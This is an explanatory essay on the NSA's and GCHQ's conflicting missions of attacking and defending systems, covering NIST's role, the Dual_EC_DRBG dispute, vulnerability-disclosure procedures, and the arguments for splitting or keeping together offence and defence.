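# Security agencies' offensive priorities and public safety, from cryptography to AI

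## How the same agencies came to attack and defend

Some intelligence agencies both break into the communications and computers of foreign states and protect those of their own. These two jobs, together called a dual mission, can conflict. The US National Security Agency (NSA) is the best-documented example. Critics have long charged that the NSA favours breaking in when the two jobs conflict, leaving ordinary users of phones, banks and websites less secure. This criticism developed around encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. It now extends to artificial intelligence because the NSA has taken on work there too.

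The older of the two jobs is signals intelligence, which means gathering information from other people's communications and electronic emissions, such as phone calls, emails and radar. Governments encrypt their most important communications, so an agency that intercepts them must also break codes. Codebreakers learn how codes fail in practice, for example when an operator reuses a key or a supposedly random number turns out to be predictable. Anyone designing a code for their own side needs the same knowledge. Few people have it, and much of it is secret, so governments have tended to give both jobs to the same staff. Britain did so in 1919 with the Government Code and Cypher School, the forerunner of GCHQ, and the United States did so with the NSA, founded in 1952.

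### The NSA's two missions

For many years the NSA called its defensive job "information assurance". The job is narrower than that term suggests because it centres on national security systems. The NSA defines these as systems that hold classified information or that the armed forces and spy agencies cannot do without, which excludes a hospital's records and a citizen's phone. In June 2026 President Trump signed a policy that designates the NSA director as national manager for these systems (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*). The agency already held that role in 2019.

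The offensive job has grown beyond listening. The DOD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, says that besides signals intelligence and information assurance, the NSA "enables computer network operations", a term that includes hacking. Spy agencies once had to intercept messages in transit, but they can now break into the computers where messages are stored.

Until 2016 the NSA had one directorate for spying on foreign targets and another for defending classified networks against spying, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NSA reorganizing with eye on digital threats* (2016). Michael Hayden, the director who set up this structure in 2000, wanted a defensive organisation that "was, and was seen to be, committed to defense", according to remarks in Fortune (2016). The appearance of commitment matters because outsiders are presumably more willing to take security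 advice from people whose job is not spying. Hayden also conceded that the technical work of the two sides had "merged more and more".

Admiral Michael Rogers, a later director, made the merger official in February 2016. He complained that the agency had created "two cylinders of excellence and then built walls of granite between them". A reorganisation called NSA21 replaced both directorates with a single Directorate of Operations. Roughly 3,000 information assurance staff were moving into it, according to MeriTalk's *The Situation Report*. Federal News Network reported that their old unit dropped "directorate" from its name and that its head took the new title of deputy national manager. The NSA (2016) said its two core missions "remain unchanged", but CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense* described offence and defence in cyber as "playing together for the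 first time". Fortune expected some people to keep worrying about the end of a "church-state separation" inside the agency.

Three years later the NSA partly reversed course. General Paul Nakasone, who followed Rogers, created a Cybersecurity Directorate that began work on 1 October 2019 under Anne Neuberger. According to the NSA (2019), the directorate was to protect national security systems and the defence industrial base, the companies that supply the military. The agency promised to "reinvigorate our white hat mission" (a white hat is a hacker who works to protect systems), and also said the directorate "unifies" foreign intelligence and cyber defence. These aims conflict less than they seem to, because the agency wanted to pass more of what it learned from signals intelligence to other agencies and to companies, as a spokesperson explained in CyberScoop's *NSA to establish new Cybersecurity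 Directorate to boost defense*. Defence again had a visible head, but she relied on the agency's intelligence side for material.

The NSA is reorganizing again. In September 2026, Matishak reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers,' including cyber* that the agency would replace its directorates with centres for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence, all due to reach full capability by January. Current and former officials now consider the 2016 merger a failure that added bureaucratic confusion. The agency's elite hacking group, Tailored Access Operations, will probably join the global intelligence centre, which would separate it from cybersecurity. Matishak's sources could not say what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies. Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, said the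 overhaul was probably necessary but warned that its success depends on how the agency carries it out (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). In early November the reorganization was still under way, alongside a hiring drive (Intelligence Online, 2026, *En parallèle de sa réorganisation, la NSA relance ses embauches*).

These reorganisations changed how closely the two staffs worked together, but both missions answered throughout to one director, who settles their disputes. The current director, General Joshua Rudd, also leads US Cyber Command, the military's force for operations in computer networks.

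### The civilian standards body

A different agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is responsible for the security of civilian government systems. It is part of the Commerce Department and issues the federal standards for encryption. This division came out of a fight in the 1980s. The encyclopedia entry *Computer Security Act of 1987* recounts that in 1984 the Reagan administration issued a directive putting the security of government computers under a council of mainly defence and intelligence agencies. Clinton Brooks, an assistant to the NSA's director, later wrote in an internal memorandum that the NSA had "engineered" the directive, and that it gave the agency's director responsibility for the security of all US information systems, cutting out the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called. The Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained the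 memorandum and posted it in its *Computer Security Act of 1987* archive.

The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, in *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), estimated that the federal government had more than 17,000 medium and large computers and would have nearly 500,000 microcomputers by 1990. The spending on them covered welfare and tax programmes as well as defence. Representative Dan Glickman introduced a bill in 1985 to give the civilian bureau the job. It failed, but a second attempt became law in January 1988 as the U.S. Congress's *Computer Security Act of 1987*.

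Under the Act, the bureau (now NIST) writes the security standards for federal systems that hold sensitive but unclassified information, and the NSA has a formally advisory role. The bureau has no authority over classified systems. It must "coordinate closely" with the NSA, among other agencies, and draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only to the extent that the bureau finds them consistent with civilian needs. Congress also gave the NSA at least one seat on a new thirteen-member advisory board and required agencies to send their security plans to both the bureau and the NSA for comment.

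But in 1989 the two agencies signed a memorandum of understanding that, in EPIC's view, tried to give the NSA power over civilian computer security after all. *Communications Privacy* (1993), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, concluded that national security and law enforcement concerns "have been driving significant NIST decisions" on encryption standards. Some of the imbalance came from staffing. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) described the NSA as having "an army of cryptographers" while NIST was a small part of a civilian agency. NIST had a legal right to refuse the NSA's advice, but that right was of little use without enough people to check the advice.

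After suspicion fell on Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST random-number standard, NIST's outside advisers on the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology wrote in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) that NIST may ask the NSA for advice but "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted". The committee also urged NIST to seek changes to its required contact with the NSA wherever that contact hindered good standards. In response, NIST (2015) put an extra $6 million into its cryptography-related work, began revising its memorandum with the NSA, and promised to publish the NSA's comments on drafts unless the law forbade it.

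U.S. law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, among other agencies. The House of Representatives voted in 2014 to remove this requirement, according to the digital-rights group Access Now, but it remains in the U.S. Code's *Computer standards program*. The same law requires NIST to invite public comment and to work with the NSA on guidelines for identifying national security systems. According to NIST (2016), technical staff from the two agencies meet monthly, and NSA employees may submit algorithms or co-write standards, though the law keeps some of their names secret. NIST acknowledged a "possibility for tension" between its mission and those of security agencies, but maintained that it makes its decisions independently.

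### Flaws and what people do with them

Most disputes about the dual mission concern weaknesses in technology. One kind of weakness is a flaw, or vulnerability, which is a mistake in a product that lets someone do what the maker never intended. For example, a bicycle lock has a flaw if it opens when someone pushes the barrel of a pen into the keyhole.

A patch repairs a bug in software, and usually arrives in an update like those a phone installs overnight. On 8 September 2026 the news site The Record reported that Microsoft had listed nearly 1,000 bugs in its monthly round of fixes, and that the US civilian cyber-defence agency was warning of attacks that already used two of them.

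An exploit is the code or method that uses a flaw to gain access or cause damage. For example, a link in a text message might use a flaw in a phone's browser to switch on the microphone when the owner taps it.

A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not know about, so no patch exists. Suppose a burglar notices that one brand of garage door opens with any remote control, and tells nobody. The company keeps selling the door, and its customers have no reason to replace theirs.

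A backdoor is a flaw that somebody put in on purpose. Many suitcase locks, for example, have a second keyhole for a master key that airport inspectors hold. Such a lock keeps out people without the key until copies spread, as happened after a newspaper published a photograph of the master keys.

"Nobody but us", which intelligence officials shorten to NOBUS, is the judgement that a weakness is safe to leave open because only one's own agency can use it. That judgement may well be correct, but it is a guess about what others can do, and it has to stay correct for as long as the weakness is left open.

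### When everyone uses the same products

An agency can both attack and defend without working against its own public. During the Second World War, British codebreakers could exploit weaknesses in German cipher machines without putting British bank customers at risk, because British banks did not use those machines. Attack and defence required the same skills but were separate problems.

Commercial encryption ended that separation. The federal government published the Data Encryption Standard in 1977, and the American financial industry had adopted it as a standard by 1981. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard, helps secure Wi-Fi networks and connections between browsers and websites. NIST says its standards underlie many products that American suppliers sell worldwide. Foreign governments, criminals and ordinary Americans may now all use the same phones, browsers and encryption.

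Suppose an NSA analyst finds a zero-day in that browser. The flaw is valuable because foreign officials use the browser. If the NSA tells the maker, the patch goes to every user, including those officials, because the maker has no practical way to send it to one side only. If the NSA keeps quiet, the officials stay exposed, but so do the pensioner and any hospital that runs the same version, and a criminal or a rival agency that finds the flaw independently can use it against them. American officials weigh such choices through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but no procedure can remove the conflict.

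Attack and defence do not always conflict. A spy who steals a password or bribes a clerk does not weaken the public's software. The NSA also has a reason to want strong products, because the government and the public use some of the same algorithms. The agency has approved some of NIST's algorithms for protecting information up to Top Secret, and a flaw in one of those would endanger the government's own secrets. However, this reason applies only to the algorithms it has approved, and the NSA charged its Cybersecurity Directorate with protecting national security systems and the defence industrial base, not the public at large. If the agency can protect those two from a flaw by some other means, leaving the flaw in everyone else's software does little harm to its defensive mission, narrowly read.

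When the two missions conflict over something that everybody uses, which one prevails? And does the answer carry over to AI?

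## The case for separating defence from offence

Critics of the dual mission argue that an agency with both jobs will usually favour spying when the two conflict, even if everyone there is honest, because the agency benefits from keeping flaws secret while other people are left at risk. They want to take defence, or at least the final decision about whether to disclose flaws, away from the people who do the spying. The argument gained force in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's secret documents.

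In *It's Time to Break Up the NSA*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2014) described an agency that "prioritizes intelligence gathering over security". He thought the NSA should hack chosen foreign targets, but that bulk collection of everyone's communications was an overreach. He most strongly criticised BULLRUN, a programme that tried to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems", because it made everyone who relied on those systems easier to attack.

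A panel that President Obama appointed after the leaks made a milder version of the same case. Its five members included Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA. *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (Clarke, Morell and colleagues, 2013) described some of the NSA's missions as "inherently conflicting". The report explained that the armed forces can use their chain of command to secretly fix a weakness in their own radios while still exploiting it in the enemy's. But nobody can give secret orders to millions of companies and households, so a fix for the public also alerts the adversary.

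Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who has twice sued the US government over encryption, accuses the NSA of weakening public security on purpose. In *NSA's influence on cryptographic standards*, Bernstein (2022) quotes a leaked budget document for the agency's SIGINT Enabling Project. The project had $275.4 million in the 2012 fiscal year to "covertly influence and/or overtly leverage" the design of commercial products so that the NSA could exploit them. According to the document, the products would still seem secure "to the consumer and other adversaries".

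The panel, by contrast, was "unaware of any vulnerability created by the US Government" that let criminals or foreign governments decrypt users' data in widely available commercial software. It added that the vast majority of widely used commercial encryption software appeared to have no backdoor for anyone, including the US government. This is evidence against very widespread sabotage, but it does not contradict the budget document. The panel spoke only of what its members knew and of most encryption software, and the budget document shows what the NSA was paying for but not which products it changed.

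### How the incentives work

Suppose an NSA team finds a flaw in a widely used router. Within weeks, the flaw may yield intelligence for senior officials, who know that the NSA supplied it. Clarke and colleagues observed that managers notice a successful break-in, while steady defensive work offers "fewer opportunities for dramatic success". People who have found a way in may also be reluctant to see it patched.

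The losses from keeping the flaw secret fall on other people, often much later, and do not come out of the NSA's budget. If a criminal gang finds the same flaw two years on, the damage might be spread over a few hundred clinics, shops and town councils, each of which knows only about its own losses. Investigators may work out how the gang got in, but they will rarely learn that the NSA already knew about the flaw. The connection comes to light mainly when somebody steals the agency's tools, as a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers did before offering them for sale in 2016. Even then, according to The Century Foundation, a think tank, the companies whose products were at risk heard nothing until the thieves announced the theft.

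An outside body could make the decision account for the public's losses, but it would need facts that the agency holds. The NSA knows how much intelligence a flaw yields, and it is often best placed to guess whether anyone else has found it. The White House's new 2017 rules for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process made the NSA the executive secretariat, which coordinates the process, and gave it control over flaws in equipment it had certified, according to The Register's *The four problems with the US government's latest rulebook on security bug* (2017). A year earlier, two former White House cybersecurity officials, Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, had recommended moving oversight of the process to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Schneier on Security's *Report on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (2016).

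Secrecy also makes mistakes hard to correct. In 2015 the NSA reported that it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cyber adviser, recalled that "very rarely did we actually declassify and inform for defense." She left government in 2009, so both statements may be true of the periods they describe, but the Century Foundation argues that outsiders cannot check such claims.

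Bernstein had the same problem with NIST. In 2021 he requested its communications with the NSA about post-quantum standards. He had received no records by August 2022, when he announced a lawsuit in *NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography* (2022) on the cr.yp.to blog. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian makes a similar complaint in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) about the encryption weaknesses that AI companies recently found. He writes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew of them.

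### The argument as a rule

The incentive argument can be written as a short rule. An agency retains a flaw when

V > w × p × L

V is the intelligence value of the flaw over some period, here one year. The chance that somebody else obtains the flaw during that year is p, and L is the loss to the public if they do. The weight the agency gives to the public's loss is w. At w = 1 the agency cares about a loss to the public as much as an equal gain in intelligence, and at w = 0 it ignores that loss.

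For a flaw with V = 10, p = 0.1 and L = 200, the expected loss to the public is 0.1 × 200 = 20. An agency that gives this loss full weight discloses the flaw, because 20 is more than 10. If w = 0.3, the loss counts as only 6, which is less than 10, so the agency retains the flaw. The decision flips at w = 0.5, so an agency could give the public's loss almost half its full weight and still make the choice that leaves the country worse off. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has published real values for V or w.

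Critics disagree about which term matters most. Schneier writes in Schneier on Security's *Hacking Team, Computer Vulnerabilities, and the NSA* that "we should patch almost every vulnerability we find", which implies that p × L nearly always exceeds V. Bernstein believes that p is high, because the Chinese government can also exploit most of the weaknesses that the NSA uses or encourages. He also believes that w is low, because he doubts that China's ability to exploit them would deter the NSA. Soghoian told The Christian Science Monitor, for *How Washington evaluates software vulnerabilities*, that "we all use the same technology", which is the simplest reason for thinking L is large.

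Lawfare's *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong*, which criticises the disclosure process from the intelligence side, accepts that an agency considering only intelligence interests would typically do best to stockpile flaws and disclose as few as possible. Such an agency would have a w of zero. The NSA's w is presumably higher, because it also has government systems to protect.

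An agency can also reach a bad decision without a low w. If it had w = 1 but wrongly believed p to be 0.04, it would put the expected loss at 8 and still retain the flaw. Outsiders cannot tell whether such a decision comes from indifference to the public or overconfidence about rivals. Better information might cure overconfidence, but an agency that discounts the public's losses will go on doing so however good its information is, which is why the critics want somebody else to decide.

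### Proposals to split the agency

The presidential panel proposed turning the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, then its defensive arm, into a separate agency inside the Defense Department (Recommendation 25). It would report to civilian policy staff under the Secretary of Defense instead of through intelligence channels. The panel would have preferred to put it in the Department of Homeland Security, but expected Congress to resist moving it out of the defence budget. The NSA would keep foreign intelligence and generally give up everything else (Recommendation 23), and different people would run the NSA and US Cyber Command (Recommendation 24). The panel also wanted the Senate to confirm the NSA's director and civilians to be eligible for the post (Recommendation 22).

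Trust was part of the reason for separating defence from offence. Companies own most of the systems that need defending, and experts told the panel they doubted the NSA's commitment to defence. Just after the agency denied knowing about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects web traffic, Julian Sanchez (2014) argued in *The NSA's Heartbleed problem is the problem with the NSA* that one agency could not credibly do both defence and offence. The journalist Noah Shachtman also thought a separate body would win more trust, and the Progressive Policy Institute endorsed his plan for a new Cyber Security Agency built from the NSA's defensive directorate.

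Moving the defenders would not by itself get more flaws patched, because the NSA's hackers would still hold whatever they found. The panel therefore made a separate proposal for reviewing zero-days (Recommendation 30). Staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, would run the reviews, and departments such as Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security would take part. In the rule, these departments' w is probably closer to 1. The government would normally get flaws patched quickly, but "in rare instances" it could briefly use one for high-priority intelligence. For encryption, the panel wanted the government to "fully support and not undermine" efforts to create standards, and not to weaken commercial software in any way (Recommendation 29).

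Schneier wrote on his blog, in *How the NSA Threatens National Security* (2014), that these recommendations were largely positive but did not go far enough. In February 2014 he proposed dividing the NSA's work three ways. Cyber Command would take over the hacking of foreign targets, as an openly military activity, and the FBI would take over surveillance of Americans. The rest of the NSA would put protecting communications ahead of intercepting them.

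By September he had gone further, proposing in an interview for ABC's *Breaking up the NSA* (2014) that defence move out of the NSA altogether, perhaps to the Commerce Department, where it could work in the open. He said "a much higher level" of government, or even NATO, should decide whether to tell Microsoft about a flaw in Windows. He conceded that a split would duplicate some work, but considered that acceptable. The panel was less worried about losing skills, since it thought attackers and defenders in different agencies "could and must" go on sharing what they learned.

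*Surreptitious surveillance* (2025), a satirical post on Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog, suggests that a defensive unit inside a spy agency may be worse than none, because the agency can abuse the trust that the unit attracts. The post presents the NSA's defensive directorate and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, as brands that spies use to sell weak standards. As evidence, Bernstein notes that NIST thanked three NSA employees for their help with Dual_EC_DRBG, the suspect random-number standard, and that one of them was later identified in print as the defensive directorate's head of standards work. The Carter administration had a similar worry, according to remarks the NSA made in 1979. The administration wanted private companies to have better communications security but found it "intolerable" for an agency whose main job was signals intelligence to provide it.

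Little of this happened. Obama left one officer in charge of both the NSA and Cyber Command, and General Rudd holds both posts today. The 2016 merger of the NSA's two directorates did the opposite of what Recommendation 25 proposed, as emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President's Review Group Recommendation* (2016) pointed out. The panel had more success with zero-days. In January 2014 Obama made disclosure the default, and an agency that wanted to keep a flaw secret had to argue its case to a review board, according to Jason Healey's *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*.

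### What the argument predicts

Under the incentive argument, the NSA would still disclose some flaws. In the example above, with w = 0.3, the agency would disclose any flaw with an intelligence value below 6. Even a perfectly public-spirited agency would retain one worth more than 20, so the bias affects only flaws worth between 6 and 20. If most flaws have little intelligence value, a biased agency could disclose 91 percent of them and still make the wrong choice about many of those that matter. A high disclosure rate is therefore weak evidence against the critics. The retention of a flaw also does little to support their case, unless the likely public loss outweighed the flaw's intelligence value.

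Several other patterns would be better evidence of whether the critics are right. If they are, the NSA's mistakes should mostly be keeping flaws that it should have disclosed. The agency should also take more care over flaws that endanger classified networks, which it must protect, than over equally serious flaws that endanger hospitals. And disclosure should rise when people outside the agency make the decision with the same facts.

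The argument would be much weaker if the NSA had repeatedly given up valuable access to protect the public, for example by strengthening a standard it could otherwise have broken. It would also be weaker if outside reviewers with full access to the files mostly agreed with the agency's choices. Healey's study comes closest to such a review, and it supports the critics. He concluded that the NSA "almost certainly should have disclosed" flaws it had held in products from the network equipment makers Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet. But he worked from interviews and public statements, and could not see what intelligence those flaws had produced.

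## The case for keeping them together, with or without outside checks

Senior officials at the NSA and at GCHQ, its British counterpart, have argued that attack and defence belong in one agency. A separate defensive agency might have fewer conflicts of interest, but in their view it would know less about how attackers work and see fewer of the flaws they use. Others accept a single agency but do not trust it to settle conflicts between its two jobs by itself, so they want outside rules that it cannot waive.

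### One pool of skills

Finding a flaw takes the same work whether the finder means to fix it or exploit it. Ian Levy was the first technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the defensive arm of GCHQ. He told the New Statesman (2019) that GCHQ wants to know of its people, "can you be a devious little sod?" When a company asked the NCSC about a product, Levy's staff treated the software as a set of rules and looked for a way around them, as a criminal would.

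Dickie George, a former head of the NSA's defensive directorate, told CyberScoop that attack and defence use "the same people, the same techniques". Chris Inglis, a former deputy director, argued that the case for working together had grown stronger because friends and enemies now use "one global network", and that each mission should use what the other learns. An agency that breaks into networks every day knows which mistakes let intruders in, and can tell defenders to fix those first.

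Critics reply that people can share skills without sharing a boss. George himself said that the two sides, then in separate directorates, had "always talked". His experience suggests that dividing an agency internally need not stop the sharing, but it is weaker evidence that two agencies with separate budgets and secrecy rules would share skills.

The critics also fear that offence will dominate defence. In 2016 the NSA's spying directorate was about twice the size of its defensive one, according to the historian Matthew Aid. Inglis called the fear "fair", but argued that merging the two would make the spies answerable for defence as well. But Curtis Dukes, the last head of the defensive directorate, said after he retired that defence might get even less attention without a leader who reported directly to the NSA's director (Menn, 2017, *A scramble at Cisco exposes uncomfortable truths about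 U.S. cyber defense*).

Rick Ledgett, then the NSA's departing deputy director, confirmed to Menn that about 90 percent of the government's cyber spending went on offence, and agreed that this was lopsided. The figure overstates the imbalance because it counts eavesdropping as offence and leaves out what companies spend on their own protection. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with Inglis's view that defence should be "job one".

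### The British model

Britain has built its national cyber defence on the shared-skills argument. Robert Hannigan ran GCHQ when the government created the NCSC, which opened officially in 2017. In *Organising a Government for Cyber* (2019), he recalled that about 15 departments, agencies and police bodies had each claimed a key role in cyber security, though few of their staff had deep technical skills. The governor of the Bank of England complained that industry was getting confusing advice from too many places. Many departments wanted to house the various teams together but keep control of their own. Ministers instead put the whole centre inside GCHQ.

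They did so partly because GCHQ had the experts and secret data, and was already detecting the most sophisticated attacks by foreign states. Another reason was that foreign intelligence agencies would share secrets with GCHQ but could not easily have dealt with a new civil service body. A separate defensive agency could hire experts over time, but might struggle much more to win foreign agencies' trust.

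Hannigan also gives the critics some of their best evidence. He says that before the NCSC existed, many people at GCHQ saw defence as "secondary and unglamorous", and a posting to it as a step backwards or downwards. He credits two earlier directors with doing much to change this. The NCSC then gave defence a public face, and its chief executive has a seat on GCHQ's board but still reports to GCHQ's director.

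The defenders have a strong formal position when GCHQ decides whether to disclose a flaw. A panel of experts from the intelligence agencies reviews it first. It then goes to an Equity Board, usually chaired by someone from the NCSC, and the NCSC's chief executive decides the cases the board passes up, according to Tech Monitor. Levy argued that this influence depends on the NCSC being inside GCHQ. If the NCSC were separate, he said in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, the spies would keep looking for flaws and the NCSC would be "much less likely to see those vulnerabilities".

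This is a good argument against simply moving the defenders out, because they cannot argue for fixing a flaw they have never heard of. It is weaker against a split that comes with a legal duty to submit every flaw for review. Even then, the defenders would depend on the spies to obey it.

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, complained in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that the people making decisions on the British panels seemed to come almost entirely from intelligence. The British and American procedures also exempt flaws that the other country has shared, according to SecurityWeek, so GCHQ could keep a flaw it got from the NSA secret without a British review.

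### When only one agency can use a flaw

Michael Hayden, the former NSA director, gave the best-known defence of leaving some weaknesses open. In *Nobody But Us*, Buchanan quotes his example of a flaw in encryption that an attacker could use only with "four acres of Cray [super]computers in the basement". Hayden said the NSA was "not ethically or legally compelled" to try to patch such a flaw, and could use it to keep Americans safe.

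Hayden was describing flaws that somebody else has almost no chance of obtaining, so p is close to zero in the retention rule, V > w × p × L. In the earlier example, even an agency that gives full weight to the public's loss should keep the flaw secret whenever p is below 0.05.

Buchanan describes a possible real case. Diffie-Hellman lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line. It relies on a very large prime number, and many systems use the same few primes. By one estimate, a computer costing several hundred million dollars could crack about one of these primes a year. Cracking one would open two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks, the encrypted connections that many companies use for remote work. Nobody outside the NSA knows for certain whether it has done this. No criminal gang could afford such a machine, but China presumably could.

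Schneier objects that people often find the same flaw at about the same time. His *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2014) points out that Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years before two researchers found it independently within two days of each other. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that a flaw that has stayed secret for years may not stay secret for another.

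Theft is a further problem. A thief can copy an exploit in seconds but cannot carry off four acres of supercomputers, so Hayden's argument is much stronger for attacks that need huge computing power than for those that exploit software flaws. He seemed to accept something like this in 2017, after hackers used a stolen NSA exploit in the WannaCry attack. "I cannot defend an agency having powerful tools if it cannot protect the tools", he said, according to Truthdig's *Former NSA Director*. Buchanan concluded that the era of "nobody but us" was ending, partly because an unknown intruder appeared to have taken over a suspected NSA backdoor in Juniper's network equipment.

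AI may lower p, the chance that others find the same flaw, for a while and then raise it. Anthropic's Mythos model found a bug that had survived for 27 years in widely used code. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Buchanan, who advises Anthropic, said that a state with such a model would almost by definition find flaws nobody else knew of. He also expected others to catch up. An agency that judged a flaw safe to keep before these models existed would need to reassess it.

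### Disclosure as disarmament

Ledgett (2017) wrote in *No, the U.S. Government Should Not Disclose All Vulnerabilities in Its Possession* that disclosing every vulnerability an agency finds would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament". American forces rely on hacking tools in war zones, and he thought giving them up would lead to deaths. He expected neither allies nor adversaries to follow the American example, and warned that allies might stop trusting the United States with their secrets. Hannigan made a similar point to The Cipher Brief, saying that an agency that wants to get into a terrorist network cannot ring up the terrorists and "ask for their login details".

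Dave Aitel, formerly of the NSA, and Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, went further in Lawfare and opposed even a general leaning towards disclosure. Patching a flaw known to American agencies weakens Russian or Chinese hacking only if those countries use the same flaw, and Aitel and Tait saw no clear evidence that they do. CyberSecPolitics (2020) argued more starkly that if China has an almost unlimited supply of exploits for Microsoft Word, losing one will hardly affect it.

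The United States, meanwhile, would lose its investment in any flaw it disclosed. Aitel and Tait wrote that an agency needs about two years to put a new flaw fully to use, and that few people can turn a flaw into a reliable exploit. They also argued that fixing flaws one at a time does little for the public, since most breaches do not involve zero-days. Without zero-days, spies might turn to riskier methods, such as human agents, or to mass surveillance that sweeps in innocent people.

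Part of this argument targets a position few critics hold. Emptywheel's *Rick Ledgett's Straw Malware* (2017) complained that Ledgett had portrayed his opponents as absolutists. Obama's review panel, for example, would have let the government use a zero-day briefly in rare cases. Ledgett's description does come close to fitting Schneier, who wants almost all vulnerabilities patched. Schneier argued in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2016) that with shared software, "either everyone is more secure, or everyone is more vulnerable".

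Aitel and Tait's claim about overlap is also hard to use for or against disclosure, because nobody can compare the American and Chinese collections. There is a tension in the wider argument too. If flaws are so plentiful that China can easily replace one it loses, the NSA should be able to do the same. But if good exploits are scarce and expensive, a patch that happens to disable a Chinese one does real damage. The case against disclosure is strongest when the NSA holds flaws that rivals are unlikely to find, which brings back all the difficulties of "nobody but us".

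Their warning about past operations is harder to answer. Suppose the NSA used a flaw to break into a Russian ministry that keeps recordings of its network traffic. Once Microsoft patches the flaw, Russian analysts know what to look for and can search the recordings, find the break-in and remove whatever the NSA left behind. For this reason Aitel and Tait called it a "mindbogglingly terrible idea" to let agencies use a flaw for a short time and then make them disclose it. But the danger arises only after an agency has used the flaw, so it is also a reason to decide about disclosure before the agency first uses it.

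### Rules the agency could not waive

Supporters of the middle position accept that governments will hack but want limits on it. The Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, called for "strong, clear procedures for disclosure" and rules for government hacking, according to Schneier on Security's *More on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (2016). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued for reforms covering both spies and police in *We Shouldn't Wait Another Fifteen Years for a Conversation About Government Hacking* (2016). Healey called the American disclosure procedure "a good process for a critical function" but wanted the president to close loopholes that the NSA and FBI appeared to have used. The procedure was presidential policy, so a later president could drop it.

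Independent votes would stop the people who gain from a secret from deciding alone whether to keep it. Just Security's *The Vulnerability Equities Process Should Consider More than Intelligence Community Needs* defended this purpose against Aitel and Tait, who objected on practical grounds. They thought that reviewing hundreds of flaws a year properly would take "an expert staff of thousands", and CyberSecPolitics (2016) doubted that any central body could know enough to judge individual flaws. But outsiders would need to vote only on the flaws that an agency wanted to keep. A small expert staff might manage that, since Healey estimated, with moderate confidence, that the NSA's whole stock was just dozens, according to Fortune (2016).

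Published counts would give outsiders something to check. Ledgett and Hannigan both put their agencies' disclosure rates above 90 percent, but an agency also "gets its numbers up", as Schneier on Security put it, by disclosing flaws it cannot use. A useful count would also show how serious the retained flaws were and how long the agency had kept them.

The third rule is civilian control of encryption standards, which NIST's outside advisers urged in 2014. It would prevent an intelligence agency from writing a standard by itself and then relying on a civilian body's reputation to get it adopted. According to Buchanan, the NSA became the "sole editor" of Dual_EC_DRBG, the suspect random-number standard. But NIST already had legal control of civilian standards and issued this one anyway, so it would also need more staff for the rule to work.

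Britain has gone furthest with outside review. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose office is known as IPCO, inspects GCHQ's decisions about flaws. These inspections were voluntary until they gained a legal basis in December 2022, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. After two visits in 2019, inspectors found that GCHQ was making "careful, evidence-based decisions" about individual flaws. But in the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*, IPCO questioned how far GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of those decisions over time.

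Careful decisions can add up to a large risk. Suppose an agency holds 50 flaws, and each has an independent 4 percent chance of reaching somebody else within a year. Keeping any one of them looks fairly safe, but the chance that at least one gets out is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87 percent. A thief who copies the whole collection could release all 50 at once. Officials who consider one flaw at a time can easily miss these risks, so somebody needs to review the whole collection.

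Advocates of a full split reply that a reviewer sees only what the agency shows. IPCO has had trouble with other parts of government. In 2025 it said that MI5, the domestic security service, had "misled" it into changing a draft report about an agent, according to Computer Weekly. In 2023 the then Foreign Secretary refused to give the commissioner certain documents, which he did not receive until September 2024. He also took on the review of GCHQ's flaws without extra money, and his budget for 2025/26 fell by about 4 percent, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025).

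### Questions of fact that divide the camps

People who would split the agencies, trust them whole or bind them with rules differ partly over how much risk to accept for the sake of intelligence. But evidence could settle, or at least narrow, much of the dispute:

- Did intelligence agencies weaken encryption standards on purpose? Retaining a flaw that someone else made is easier to defend than planting one. Deliberate sabotage would make it hard to leave an agency to police itself.
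- Do disclosure rules bind? If agencies can route their most valuable flaws around the rules, the middle position loses much of its appeal.
- What have retained flaws cost the public? Ledgett argued that the WannaCry attackers would probably have used other tools if they had not had the NSA's. If he is right, the cost of keeping that flaw was smaller than the damage suggests.
- How often do the agencies strengthen public security, and do they ever give up valuable access to do it?
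- Can outsiders rely on the agencies' advice? Honest advice is of little use to people who have good reason to doubt it, and most of them cannot check the mathematics themselves.
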